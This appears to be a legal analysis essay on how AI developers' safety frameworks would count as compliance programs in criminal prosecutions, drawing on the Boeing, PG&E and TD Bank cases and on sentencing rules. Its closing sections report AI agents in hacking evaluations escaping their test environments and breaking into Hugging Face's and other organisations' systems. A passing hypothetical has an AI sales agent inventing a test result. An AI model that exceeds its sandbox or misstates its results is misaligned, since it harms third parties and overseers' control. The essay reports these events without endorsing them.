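The first complaint should worry AI developers most. Between 2021 and 2023, several Boeing safety assessments correctly identified out-of-order work as a danger, much as a developer identifies dangers under its framework. Prosecutors then cited those assessments as evidence that Boeing knew about the danger. In their view, senior executives had cared more about moving aircraft through the factory than about fixing the problem. A developer whose safety scientists and compliance staff rarely talk to each other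 could easily be in the same position.

The plea agreement attributes these conclusions to the prosecutors alone. No judge had to confirm them, because Boeing's 2021 agreement let the Justice Department decide for itself whether the company had breached it.

In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, accept an outside monitor for three years and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. According to Fortune (2025), he said diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor. He also objected that Boeing could veto a candidate.

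The department then gave up on a conviction. Under the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed that May, Boeing had to pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and make the same investment in compliance and safety. It would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. The department credited Boeing for "meaningful improvements" to its program and noted that the FAA was watching the company more closely.

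O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he criticised the department for letting Boeing choose its own consultant after insisting a year earlier that the company could not reform itself. He called the claim that prosecutors might lose at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. But he held that he could not refuse a dismissal that prosecutors had requested in good faith. Some of the families challenged the outcome and lost in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court refused to rehear the case that May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

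Prosecutors called Boeing's compliance program inadequate in 2024 but gave it as part of their reason for leniency in 2025. Boeing had improved the program in the meantime, but O'Connor did not think the improvements explained the change. A developer's lawyers can't safely assume that different prosecutors, or even the same ones a year later, would judge its framework the same way.

The comparison with AI is weak in two ways. Boeing had signed a contract with the government to run an anti-fraud program, so running a poor one was itself a breach. No AI developer is known to have signed such a contract. Boeing also had to certify to a federal agency that every aircraft matched an approved design, whereas no federal agency approves AI model designs in this way.

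### What Pacific Gas and Electric's risk policy proved

In September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In August 2016, a federal jury convicted PG&E of five willful violations of the Pipeline Safety Act and of obstructing the investigation into the explosion.

The safety charges against PG&E were about how it had managed risk, not whether it had caused the explosion, and KQED (2016) reported that the judge strictly limited evidence about the explosion. According to the Justice Department's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*, the evidence showed that the company had willfully failed to identify threats to its larger pipelines and to investigate the threats it did find. It had also failed to treat pipelines as high-risk after their pressure had risen too far,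 although federal rules required it to.

PG&E had a written policy on manufacturing defects in its pipelines. Under this policy, the company did not treat many of its oldest pipelines as high-risk, even though they ran through urban and residential areas. A company can sometimes blame a bad decision on one careless engineer, but that is much harder if the engineer followed company policy.

PG&E made things worse by disowning the policy. It gave a version to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency investigating the explosion, then sent a letter to withdraw it, claiming it was an unapproved draft handed over by mistake. PG&E had in fact operated under the policy from 2009 until April 2011. The jury found that the company had corruptly tried to influence or impede the investigation.

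This part of the case applies to AI developers most directly, because obstructing a federal investigation is a crime in any industry. Developers revise their frameworks often, and some have more than one. Suppose investigators asked which rules had applied to a release, and the company sent a later, looser version or described the stricter one as an unused draft. If staff had actually been working under the stricter version, the company could face the same charge as PG&E. A company should keep every version and record which one it applied to each release, so that it doesn't send investigators the wrong one by mistake.

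The jury acquitted PG&E on six counts, which *PG&E Convicted Of Obstructing Blast Probe, Breaking Safety Laws* (Egelko, 2016) described as charges of deliberately failing to keep proper records of tests and repairs. The Justice Department still said after the verdict that the evidence had proved willful failures in record-keeping.

PG&E's lawyers argued that its engineers had faced many confusing federal rules about which tests to use on which pipelines. OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex when it called its own framework ambiguous. A jury would probably have less sympathy for this argument from a company that wrote the rules itself.

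But OpenAI would have a defence that PG&E lacked. Willfully breaking the federal pipeline rules is a crime, so prosecutors could convict PG&E by proving that it knew the rules and chose not to follow them. A developer does not commit a federal crime merely by ranking a model's risks badly under its own framework.

At sentencing, the judge fined PG&E $3 million, the maximum for the counts on which it was convicted, and put it on probation for five years, according to the Justice Department's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*. Prosecutors had earlier dropped a potential penalty of $562 million, according to the Associated Press' *PG&E found guilty of obstructing investigators*. The judge also gave PG&E six months to develop an effective compliance and ethics program that would prevent crimes involving the safety of its gas pipelines. A pipeline company's compliance program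 therefore serves much the same purpose as its safety program.

### The bank that broke the law by having a weak program

In most cases, a company with a weak program only loses leniency. For banks, though, Congress has made it a crime to willfully fail to maintain an adequate program against money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to commit this crime, to fail to file accurate reports on large cash transactions, and to launder money.

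The IRS, the federal tax agency, helped investigate TD Bank. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), parts of the bank's program "appeared adequate on paper". But senior executives insisted that the budget stay flat even as profits and risks grew, and the bank postponed or cancelled projects it needed. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly warned about its transaction monitoring system, but the bank hardly changed it between 2014 and 2022. The bank intentionally left whole categories of payment out of the automatic checks, so it did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024.

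Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. One network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep its transactions going through, and five employees helped another network withdraw money in Colombia. The bank agreed to pay almost $1.9 billion and accept an outside monitor for three years.

An AI developer could leave behind similar evidence. If Anthropic's executives ignored a specific warning in the internal criticism of a risk report, and someone at the company then committed the crime it described, a prosecutor would show the jury that criticism early in the trial. Records showing that the company refused every request for more testing staff because of cost would be much like the evidence of TD Bank's fixed budget.

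Whether a gap in the controls was deliberate would also matter. TD Bank chose which payments to leave unmonitored, but Anthropic blames a software flag for the long gap in its biological filters. If that explanation is right, Anthropic's failure was careless rather than willful, and most serious crimes require more than carelessness.

No federal law makes it a crime to run a bad AI safety program, so a prosecutor could not copy the TD Bank case. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no existing offence "squarely fits" the intrusion into Hugging Face, and cites TD Bank as evidence that Congress is willing to punish a compliance failure in itself. Slabe proposes a new crime for companies whose AI systems cause serious harm, with a defence for those that can prove they took reasonable precautions. If Congress enacted it, a company's safety framework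 would become central evidence at trial. Without such a law, prosecutors have to start with an ordinary crime, such as fraud.

### A framework as proof of knowledge

A framework could help prove the mens rea of an ordinary crime, because developers use these documents to describe publicly, before any harm occurs, how their products might help kill large numbers of people. Suppose a company writes that any model above a certain threshold could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Tests show that its new model is above the threshold, but executives release it without the required safeguards, and somebody uses it in an attack. A prosecutor could use the framework to prove that the company understood the danger, and the test results to prove that it knew the new model posed it.

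This would be most useful for a charge based on recklessness, such as reckless homicide, because executives who had approved the threshold would struggle to claim they were unaware of the risk. They could still argue that taking the risk was justified. An honest and thorough written analysis of the remaining risk, completed before the release, would help them.

A charge of aiding a customer's crime would require proof that someone knew about that particular crime. A framework is much weaker proof of this, so a prosecutor would need something more specific, such as a report about the customer's account.

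Willful blindness can sometimes take the place of knowledge. Courts generally require proof that a person believed something was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Suppose a manager cancels a safety test because a colleague has warned that the model will fail. The manager might say that the test seemed unnecessary, but if the company has a safety framework, the prosecutor can point to the rule that required the test and the company's explanation of why it mattered.

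The prosecutor would still have to show that a given manager knew what the framework said. Its presence on the company's website would not prove that, but training records often would. The records that protected Morgan Stanley also made it hard for Peterson to claim ignorance, and a federal prosecutor emphasised that he had evaded the controls "despite years of training". He received nine months in prison, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

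Such records could both help and hurt an AI developer in the same case. If a trained manager breaks the law partly for the company's benefit, a court will normally attribute the manager's knowledge to the company. The training log then helps prove the crime, although it also supports the company's request for leniency. A developer is still better off keeping the log, because emails and test results will often prove what the manager knew anyway, and without the log the company would have less evidence that it tried to prevent the crime.

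### When a framework becomes a false statement

A framework can also be the central false statement in a fraud case. It is a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. When Boeing's agreement ends, the chief executive and the chief compliance officer must certify that the company has met its compliance obligations, and the agreement treats that certificate as a material statement to the government under this law. If they signed it knowing that the compliance program had not been put into practice, they could commit a new crime.

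Developers don't give the Justice Department a certificate like this for their frameworks. But a developer might send its framework to a federal agency that is considering buying its models, or describe it to potential investors. If the developer claimed to follow rules it knew it was not following, it could be charged with making false statements to the agency or with defrauding the investors. SB 53 separately imposes civil penalties for materially false statements about compliance with a framework.

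A fraud case would depend heavily on the wording. Investigators can check whether a statement about current practice, such as "We run our models in isolated environments," is true. "We will test every model before release" is a promise, and breaking a promise is not fraud in itself. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company never meant to keep it, or kept repeating it after the tests had stopped. For example, xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card does not by itself prove that anyone lied.

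An honest mistake is not fraud, but the danger grows once someone discovers it. If the security team learns that some models are not isolated, and the sales team keeps telling customers that they all are, a prosecutor will ask whether anybody told the sales team. Prosecutors in the Boeing case similarly feared that employees would certify aircraft as safe based on factory records that the company had reason to distrust.

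A lie about most AI frameworks would be harder to prove than a lie about an aircraft. When Boeing certifies an aircraft, it says that the aircraft matches an approved design and is in a condition for safe operation, and inspectors can check the aircraft against the design. A developer may say only that its safeguards are "appropriate" or "sufficient", and experts can honestly disagree about whether they are.

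### What developers could say in their defence

A defence lawyer would first point out that much of a framework is about the future. Companies can't be sure what their next models will be able to do, and courts often treat general statements of ambition as too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. Federal securities law also protects some forward-looking statements with proper warnings. But that protection applies in private lawsuits, not criminal prosecutions, and it does not cover false descriptions of what a company is doing now.

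The lawyer would add that developers openly reserve the right to revise their frameworks, so nobody could reasonably take a rule as a permanent guarantee. This is a good response to a complaint that a rule has changed, but a poor one if the company broke the rule before changing it.

A developer that wants credit for its compliance program has to show that it required employees to follow the framework. If it also tells the prosecutor that the framework was only a statement of hopes, it loses much of that credit. The company could avoid this by clearly marking, before any investigation, which parts of the framework are binding rules and which are plans.

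The developers' best argument is that if prosecutors treat every written worry as evidence of guilt, companies will write down fewer worries and the public will learn less about the risks. The four cases give this argument some support. In April 2024, Boeing told prosecutors that workers at its South Carolina factory had falsely signed off work. The Justice Department declared a breach the next month and later included the incident in its reasons. PG&E's trial could also suggest that it is safer to write less, because the jury acquitted the company over records it had allegedly failed to keep but convicted it of obstruction over a policy it had written down.

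Advising a company not to have a written safety policy would usually be a mistake. Morgan Stanley reported its employee's crime and paid no penalty. TD Bank did not report itself and was slow to raise relevant concerns during the investigation, so it received only a 20% reduction for partial cooperation and remediation. PG&E was convicted of obstruction because it lied about its policy, not because it had one. SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a framework, so in practice they can choose only how precise to make it.

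Prosecutors could still do more to protect companies that keep honest records of danger. They could give credit to a developer that recorded a danger and took reasonable steps against it, even if the steps failed, and treat most harshly the managers who saw a warning and did nothing. This protection would depend on prosecutors' discretion, because federal courts generally do not recognise a privilege for a company's criticism of itself.

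Because confidential legal advice is privileged, a nervous developer might move its frankest discussions of risk into meetings with lawyers. This would normally keep the notes from prosecutors, but it might also keep warnings from the engineers who needed them. To use those discussions later as evidence of its care, the company would probably have to waive the privilege.

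## How much protection a qualifying framework would give

Suppose a developer's framework and ordinary compliance rules fit together, staff follow both, and prosecutors accept the combination as an effective compliance program. An employee still commits a crime, partly for the company's benefit, so the company is guilty too. How much the program helps then depends heavily on what the company does after it discovers the crime.

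### What a company must do to avoid a charge

The best outcome in a federal case is a declination, and a good program does not earn one by itself. On 10 March 2026, the Department of Justice announced its first Corporate Enforcement Policy for the whole department, covering every corporate criminal case except antitrust. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors will not charge a company if it meets four conditions:

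1. It voluntarily reported the misconduct to the department.
2. It cooperated fully, which includes handing over the facts about every individual involved.
3. It fixed the problem promptly and properly.
4. There were no aggravating circumstances, such as very serious or widespread misconduct, severe harm, or a recent criminal record.

The company must also give up what it gained and compensate any victims.

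The program matters mainly under the third condition. Paul, Weiss explains that the department expects companies to find the root causes of the misconduct and to have an effective compliance program based on their risks. A company can build that program after the crime. A developer that has an excellent framework but doesn't report a fraud could therefore do worse than one that has a poor framework but reports the fraud and then improves its controls.

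A report counts as voluntary only if the department did not already know about the misconduct and the company had no existing duty to disclose it. The company must also come forward reasonably promptly, and before exposure or an investigation is imminent.

Frontier developers could fail this test in unusual ways. Several have promised to be open about incidents. If a developer publishes a candid blog post before its lawyers have considered whether anyone broke the law, prosecutors may learn of the conduct from the post before the developer reports it to them. SB 53 creates a similar problem. A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* notes that a report made only to a state government generally does not qualify, although prosecutors may accept one made in good faith. An incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services would therefore probably not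 be enough, and once California had passed it on, the Justice Department would already know about the incident. A developer that suspects a crime should contact federal prosecutors before it files or publishes anything.

An employee may report the misconduct to the department before the company does. If the employee also reported it internally, the company can still qualify by coming forward as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after it received the internal report, even if no lawyer read the report until later. If a complaint about an altered test result went into OpenAI's safety track, which has no stated deadline, much of that time could pass before anyone recognised it as a report of fraud.

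### How a good program helps with this

A company cannot report a crime it has not found. McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* describes the policy as an incentive to build programs that catch reports of misconduct and pass them to the right people. Smalley reports that the department's December 2026 memo on AI cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released that September, and similarly says companies should have rigorous controls to detect problems quickly and fix them.

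A framework can do a good deal to help a company find and report misconduct before the Justice Department learns of it. For example, if the framework requires a separate team to repeat important tests, that team may notice a falsified result within days, and the company can then investigate and report it.

Several companies have received declinations under the policy. The first public example was Balt, a French medical device company, which still had to give up $1.2 million in profits, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy Gets Its First Real-World Test*. *DOJ Declines $70 Million Export Control Case* (Erskine, 2026) describes prosecutors' decision in June not to charge the German manufacturer Bosch as the National Security Division's first declination under the policy. In July, the department's new fraud division announced its first declination, for Campus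 Eye Management, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses First DOJ Fraud Declination*.

Bosch's case is the most encouraging for AI developers, who could easily break export law by accident or through a careless employee. But none of these companies is a frontier developer, and none of their cases involved a dangerous model.

A declination could be much harder to get because severe harm, which the frameworks are meant to prevent, is an aggravating circumstance that can lead prosecutors to refuse one. If staff committed a crime that led to thousands of deaths, the framework would be highly relevant, but the company would be least able to benefit from the policy. Prosecutors may still decline such a case after weighing the harm against the company's disclosure, cooperation and remediation, but they would be under great pressure to prosecute.

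A declination under the policy also protects only the company. To get one, the company has to give prosecutors the facts about the individuals responsible, so an executive who ordered staff to skip a test could go to prison on evidence their employer provided.

### Near misses

A company that cooperates and repairs the damage can narrowly miss a declination because its report did not meet the department's definition of voluntary or because there were aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors then offer a non-prosecution agreement that lasts less than three years and requires no outside monitor. They also take 50 to 75% off the low end of the fine range in the sentencing guidelines. They can refuse these terms if there are several aggravating circumstances or if any are particularly egregious.

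Extreme Networks was the first company to receive such an agreement, in October 2026. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) explains that the company had sold networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer with a sanctioned owner. The company reported itself only when press coverage was imminent, so it did not qualify for a declination, but the department credited its earlier good-faith investigation. It paid about $976,000, half as a fine and half as forfeiture.

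An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Reporters and watchdog groups follow the leading companies closely, and a technical investigation can take weeks. A developer that waited until it understood every log could lose its declination because a newspaper reported the misconduct first. It would usually do better to tell prosecutors what it knew and promise to provide the rest later.

If a company does not qualify for either a declination or these near-miss terms, prosecutors choose the outcome themselves and can take no more than 50% off the fine.

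### Declinations outside the policy

Prosecutors may also decline to charge a company for reasons unrelated to the Corporate Enforcement Policy. Paul, Weiss notes that the policy expressly preserves this discretion. The compliance program matters more directly to this decision, because its quality is one of the factors in the Justice Manual's general charging principles. Other factors include the seriousness of the offence, the company's history and the harm a conviction would do to innocent people.

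A defence lawyer could argue that one employee evaded a strong program and that prosecuting the employee is enough. Prosecutors declined to charge Morgan Stanley in 2012 partly because of this kind of argument, though the bank had also reported itself. Nobody can quantify how much the program would help, and a prosecutor who thought the crime was serious enough could charge the company anyway.

MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that prosecutors in the new division must also follow the Justice Department's department-wide policies on companies, so a developer accused of misleading investors should expect the same rules there.

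### What the credit does to a fine

If the company pleads guilty or a jury convicts it, the value of a program becomes easier to calculate. The judge starts with a base fine, the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

This example uses a base fine of $50 million, the table's figure for offence level 34 in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's November 2025 manual. In its *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the Commission raised the figure to $70 million, but only for offences committed on or after 1 November 2026. A level 34 offence from the summer of 2026 would still have a base fine of $50 million, unless the gain or loss was larger.

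The judge then works out the culpability score, which starts at five points for every company. At five points, the fine range is one to two times the base fine, or $50 million to $100 million. An effective compliance program takes off three points, which lowers the range to 0.4 to 0.8 times the base fine, or $20 million to $40 million.

The credit is worth more to some companies than to others, as the table shows. Each row uses a base fine of $50 million.

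| What happened | Score and range without the credit | Score and range with the credit |
|---|---|---|
| No managers involved; the company does not cooperate | 5: $50m–$100m | 2: $20m–$40m |
| No managers involved; the company cooperates fully and accepts responsibility | 3: $30m–$60m | 0: $2.5m–$10m |
| As above, and the company reported itself in time | 0: $2.5m–$10m | −3: $2.5m–$10m |
| A middle manager took part; at least 50 employees | 7: $70m–$140m | 4: $40m–$80m, if the company can show its program was effective |
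| A senior executive took part; 1,000 to 4,999 employees | 9: $90m–$180m | Normally unavailable |
| A senior executive took part; 5,000 or more employees | 10: $100m–$200m | Normally unavailable |

The credit helps most when the company cooperates after being caught, because it then cuts the bottom of the fine range by more than 90%. It doesn't lower the range for a company that reported itself in time, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility if no managers were involved and nothing else raised the score, because that company already gets the lowest multipliers. If a middle manager had taken part, the same company would have a score of two before the credit, which would then lower its range from $20 million–$40 million to $2.5 million–$10 million. A judge may take a score below zero into account when choosing a fine within the range.

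The calculation also affects settlements that never reach a judge, because prosecutors apply their discounts to the same range. If the report by the company in the second row was a near miss, a discount of 50 to 75% off the low end would leave a fine of $7.5 million to $15 million without credit for its program, or about $0.6 million to $1.25 million with it.

A framework that falls short of §8B2.1 could still lower a developer's fine. When choosing a fine within the range, a judge considers whether the company partly met the conditions for a reduction. If the range were $50 million to $100 million, a developer with good monitoring but poor staff training might be fined $60 million instead of $90 million. But the judge also considers the lack of an effective program at the time of the offence, so the same shortcomings could count against the developer.

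The fine cannot exceed the statutory maximum, which is why PG&E paid only $3 million. The court also adds to the fine any profit from the crime that the company has not already given up, and a good compliance program does not reduce that amount.

Even the full credit may not matter much to the largest developers. A saving of $30 million would be trivial for OpenAI, for example, while a conviction could cost it far more by making it harder to win government contracts or by frightening investors. The program's influence on the decision to charge is therefore probably worth more than its effect on the fine, although only the fine is calculated by a formula.

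### How a company loses the credit

If a senior executive was involved in the offense, the company normally loses the credit, and its score rises by four points if it has at least 1,000 employees or by five if it has at least 5,000. If the person involved was a manager with substantial authority but not a senior executive, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective unless the company shows otherwise. At an AI developer, the head of an evaluation team might be such a manager.

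The exception has strict conditions. The people running the program must have direct access to the board, and none of them may have been involved in the offence. The program must have detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly. Suppose a developer with 1,000 to 4,999 employees meets all these conditions after a senior executive commits fraud. If it also cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, it can lose another five points for reporting itself. Its score would fall from nine to one, and its range would fall from $90 million to $180 million down to $10 million to $20 million.

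If a developer presents its framework as its compliance program, the people in charge of the framework would probably count under these rules as people in charge of the program. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer knew that an executive was lying about test results and let it continue, the company would lose the credit and could not use the exception. The same would happen if a fairly junior employee who ran the program day to day knew about the lying and let it continue.

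A company also loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence after learning of it. The Commission allows a reasonable time for an internal investigation, and a company need not report if it reasonably concludes that nobody committed an offence. A company might justify a delay of several weeks to reconstruct what hundreds of AI agents did, but not a delay to wait for a product launch.

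The sentencing rules on where to report are looser than those in the Corporate Enforcement Policy. A report to state law enforcement or a state regulator can count if that office has jurisdiction over the matter. A developer that reported a fraud only to the California Attorney General might therefore keep its program credit but lose its chance of a declination.

Obstruction adds three points to the score, as many as a good program takes off, though it does not formally cancel the credit. A manager who deletes logs to protect the company could therefore offset the entire reduction.

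### Offences without a fine table

The score matters only for offences that the Commission lists in §8C2.1, which include most fraud, bribery, money laundering and price-fixing. The list omits export violations, obstruction and environmental crimes, among others. Judges set fines for the omitted offences under general sentencing statutes. One of these statutes requires judges to consider what a company has done to discipline those responsible and prevent another offence, so a program can still help, but it doesn't earn a fixed reduction.

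If a company is guilty of both fraud and obstruction, the judge calculates the fine for the fraud under the guidelines and adds an amount for the obstruction. The credit for a compliance program reduces only the fine for the fraud.

A program can also affect probation. A judge must put a company with at least 50 employees on probation if it has no effective program at the time of sentencing. A developer could therefore avoid probation on this ground by repairing its program while the case is pending, though it might get probation for another reason, such as needing time to pay.

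### How often judges give the credit

Only 11 of the 4,946 organisations that judges sentenced between 1992 and 2021 received the three-point reduction, or about one in 450, according to the Commission's review of its first thirty years of data. The rate among eligible organisations was a little higher, because many of the 4,946 had committed offences for which the reduction was not available.

The latest yearly figures avoid this problem. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, judges sentenced 110 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year and used the fine formula for 36 of them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* breaks down the scores of those 36:

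| Factor | Organisations, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Effective compliance program | 1 |
| Reported itself | 0 |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 15 |
| Accepted responsibility only | 14 |
| Extra points for managers' involvement or tolerance | 24 |
| Obstructed justice | 5 |

One reason for the low number is the rule about managers. Since 24 of the 36 organisations had a manager who took part in the crime or tolerated it, at most twelve had a clear path to the credit. Another reason is that many were too small to have much of a program. Two-thirds of all the organisations sentenced that year had fewer than 50 employees, and only 19% had 1,000 or more.

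The other reason is a selection effect. A company with a good program may prevent the crime. If it does not, it may find the crime early, report it and get a declination, as Balt did. Prosecutors may also give it a non-prosecution or deferred prosecution agreement, and the Commission does not collect data on those. Most companies with good programs therefore probably never reach sentencing, so the number of credits judges give probably understates how much protection a good program provides.

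None of the 36 organisations in the sentencing data, for example, received credit for self-reporting, yet prosecutors announced in 2026 that they had declined to prosecute several companies that had reported themselves. The sentencing data alone therefore understate how much self-reporting can help a company.

The selection effect does not prove that programs work, though. The same numbers would appear if judges applied §8B2.1 so strictly that hardly any company could pass, or if large companies avoided convictions because they had better lawyers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know about the programs of companies that prosecutors investigated but did not charge, and prosecutors rarely publish that. The new policy requires prosecutors to explain in their agreements why a company received the cooperation credit it did, which should help a little.

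An AI developer that needs the three points has already lost the most valuable protection its program could have given it.

### The British defence of reasonable procedures

In Britain, a compliance program can sometimes prevent a conviction. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation. But as Slabe explains, it has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Similar offences cover bribery and tax evasion.

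If a salesperson in a developer's London office told a hospital that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, the company would normally be guilty under the American rule, however good its procedures were. Under section 199, the verdict would depend largely on what the company had done to stop its sales staff from lying.

A frontier safety framework might show that the company had tested the model and recorded the failure, but that would be only part of the defence. The defence concerns procedures for preventing fraud, so the court would want to know whether anyone had compared sales claims with test results. A developer without that check would probably lose, even if it had a thorough plan for managing biological weapons risks.

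A British company can also be guilty of the fraud itself if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority, and reasonable procedures are no defence to that charge. As with the American sentencing credit, a program protects a company much better from liability for crimes by ordinary employees than for crimes by its leaders.

The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes the most complex fraud and bribery cases, has published guidance on how it evaluates compliance programs. Its prosecutors consider the quality of a program when they decide whether to charge a company, whether to offer a deferred prosecution agreement, and whether the company has a defence. They assess the program both at the time of the offence and now. Like American prosecutors, they want evidence that it works in practice, and without that evidence even an impressive published framework would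 give a developer little protection in either country.

Britain's offence would not solve the problem of AI systems that act on their own, because it still requires a person to have committed fraud. If an AI sales agent invented the test result and nobody at the company knew, prosecutors would struggle to find such a person.

### Slabe's proposal for harm caused by AI

Slabe wants to adapt the British model to harm caused by AI systems. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Using a model internally would count as deploying it. Prosecutors would not have to show that the system or any employee had a guilty mind. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

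A framework would fit this defence far better than it fits §8B2.1, because the defence would concern precautions about the model's behaviour rather than employees' crimes. Thresholds, tests, isolation and monitoring would be directly relevant. In Slabe's words, a prosecution would become "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public".

Anthropic's disclosures suggest what such a trial might involve. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company reviewed its past evaluations and found three intrusions that it had not noticed at the time. Slabe reports that Anthropic blamed the unsealed test environments on "a misunderstanding." If the harm had been above the threshold, Anthropic would have had the burden of giving a jury good answers about who was supposed to check that the environments were sealed, whether the framework required this check, and why nobody noticed the intrusions.

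Slabe prefers a new offence to Diamantis's idea of treating algorithms as employees. Under respondeat superior, the quality of a company's safeguards has no bearing on its guilt. Diamantis would also have courts infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which Slabe thinks may be difficult to prove. A new offence would avoid both problems. Slabe also considers strict liability, under which companies could be convicted however careful they had been. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability in civil cases, where the main aim is compensation, and Slabe is sympathetic. But Slabe thinks a criminal conviction would mean less if a company could receive one after doing everything right, and that the threat might discourage useful research.

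Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it has most of the evidence. This is sensible, since an outsider would find it very hard to reconstruct how a developer tested and contained its models. But once an AI system has caused a disaster, almost any precaution that failed can look inadequate in hindsight, and jurors would have few comparable companies to use as a standard. So Slabe's claim that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about" seems too optimistic.

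An objection from the other side is that a complete defence could encourage cosmetic programs. Krawiec warned that companies build them when the law rewards having a program, and a complete defence is a much bigger reward than three points off a score. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring proof that the company had tested its precautions and acted on the results. Even with that change, the proposal would give developers a stronger legal reason to maintain good frameworks than current federal criminal law does.

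### State prosecutors

Florida may create new penalties before Congress does. WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reported in September that Attorney General James Uthmeier would push for laws imposing criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes.

The value of a framework under such a law would depend on how legislators defined the offence. If they kept the ordinary requirements of knowledge and intent, a framework would be useful mainly as evidence on those two points. If they punished companies whenever a chatbot helped a criminal, a developer would need a defence based on its precautions. Without one, it could be guilty because it missed a single dangerous request, even if it had blocked nearly all the others.

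Federal leniency does not bind state prosecutors, who have wide powers under existing law. Paul, Weiss notes that the Corporate Enforcement Policy applies to cases "handled by the Department", and the organizational guidelines are for federal judges. A state can prosecute a company even if the Justice Department has declined to prosecute the same conduct, because the constitutional rule against double jeopardy does not stop separate governments from enforcing their own laws.

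The federal policy does not cover state cases such as Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, which makes reporting to the federal government riskier. A developer might disclose everything it knows, receive a federal declination, and then face a state prosecutor who wants the same documents. Its lawyers would have to consider approaching the relevant states at the same time, with no promise of similar treatment.

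## Two investigations of 2026 as tests

OpenAI has been dealing with both federal and state authorities since July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Florida was already criminally investigating the company over a shooting at a university. No criminal charges against OpenAI are publicly known in either matter, but enough is public to apply the prosecutors' criteria to real events.

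### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. It ran the models in an environment with no direct internet access.

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a technical report that August. The AI agents in the test ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems. They downloaded four private code repositories.

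Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded actions by an AI system the company could not identify. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and had already told law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public a day later.

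The two accounts agree on nearly everything. OpenAI wrote in its first post that its own security team had discovered the activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and published a description of it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models had entered other organisations' production systems during hacking tests, and that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a "misconfiguration" had left some of the test environments connected, so the models did not have to break out as OpenAI's agents had.

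### Why a hacking charge is uncertain

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes only intentional access. OpenAI's staff wanted the models to hack the targets in the test, but no employee is known to have wanted them to hack Hugging Face.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That would help OpenAI with a prosecutor deciding whether to charge, but the basic offence requires intent to get in, not malice. An engineer who knowingly let the agents into Hugging Face's systems out of curiosity could still be guilty.

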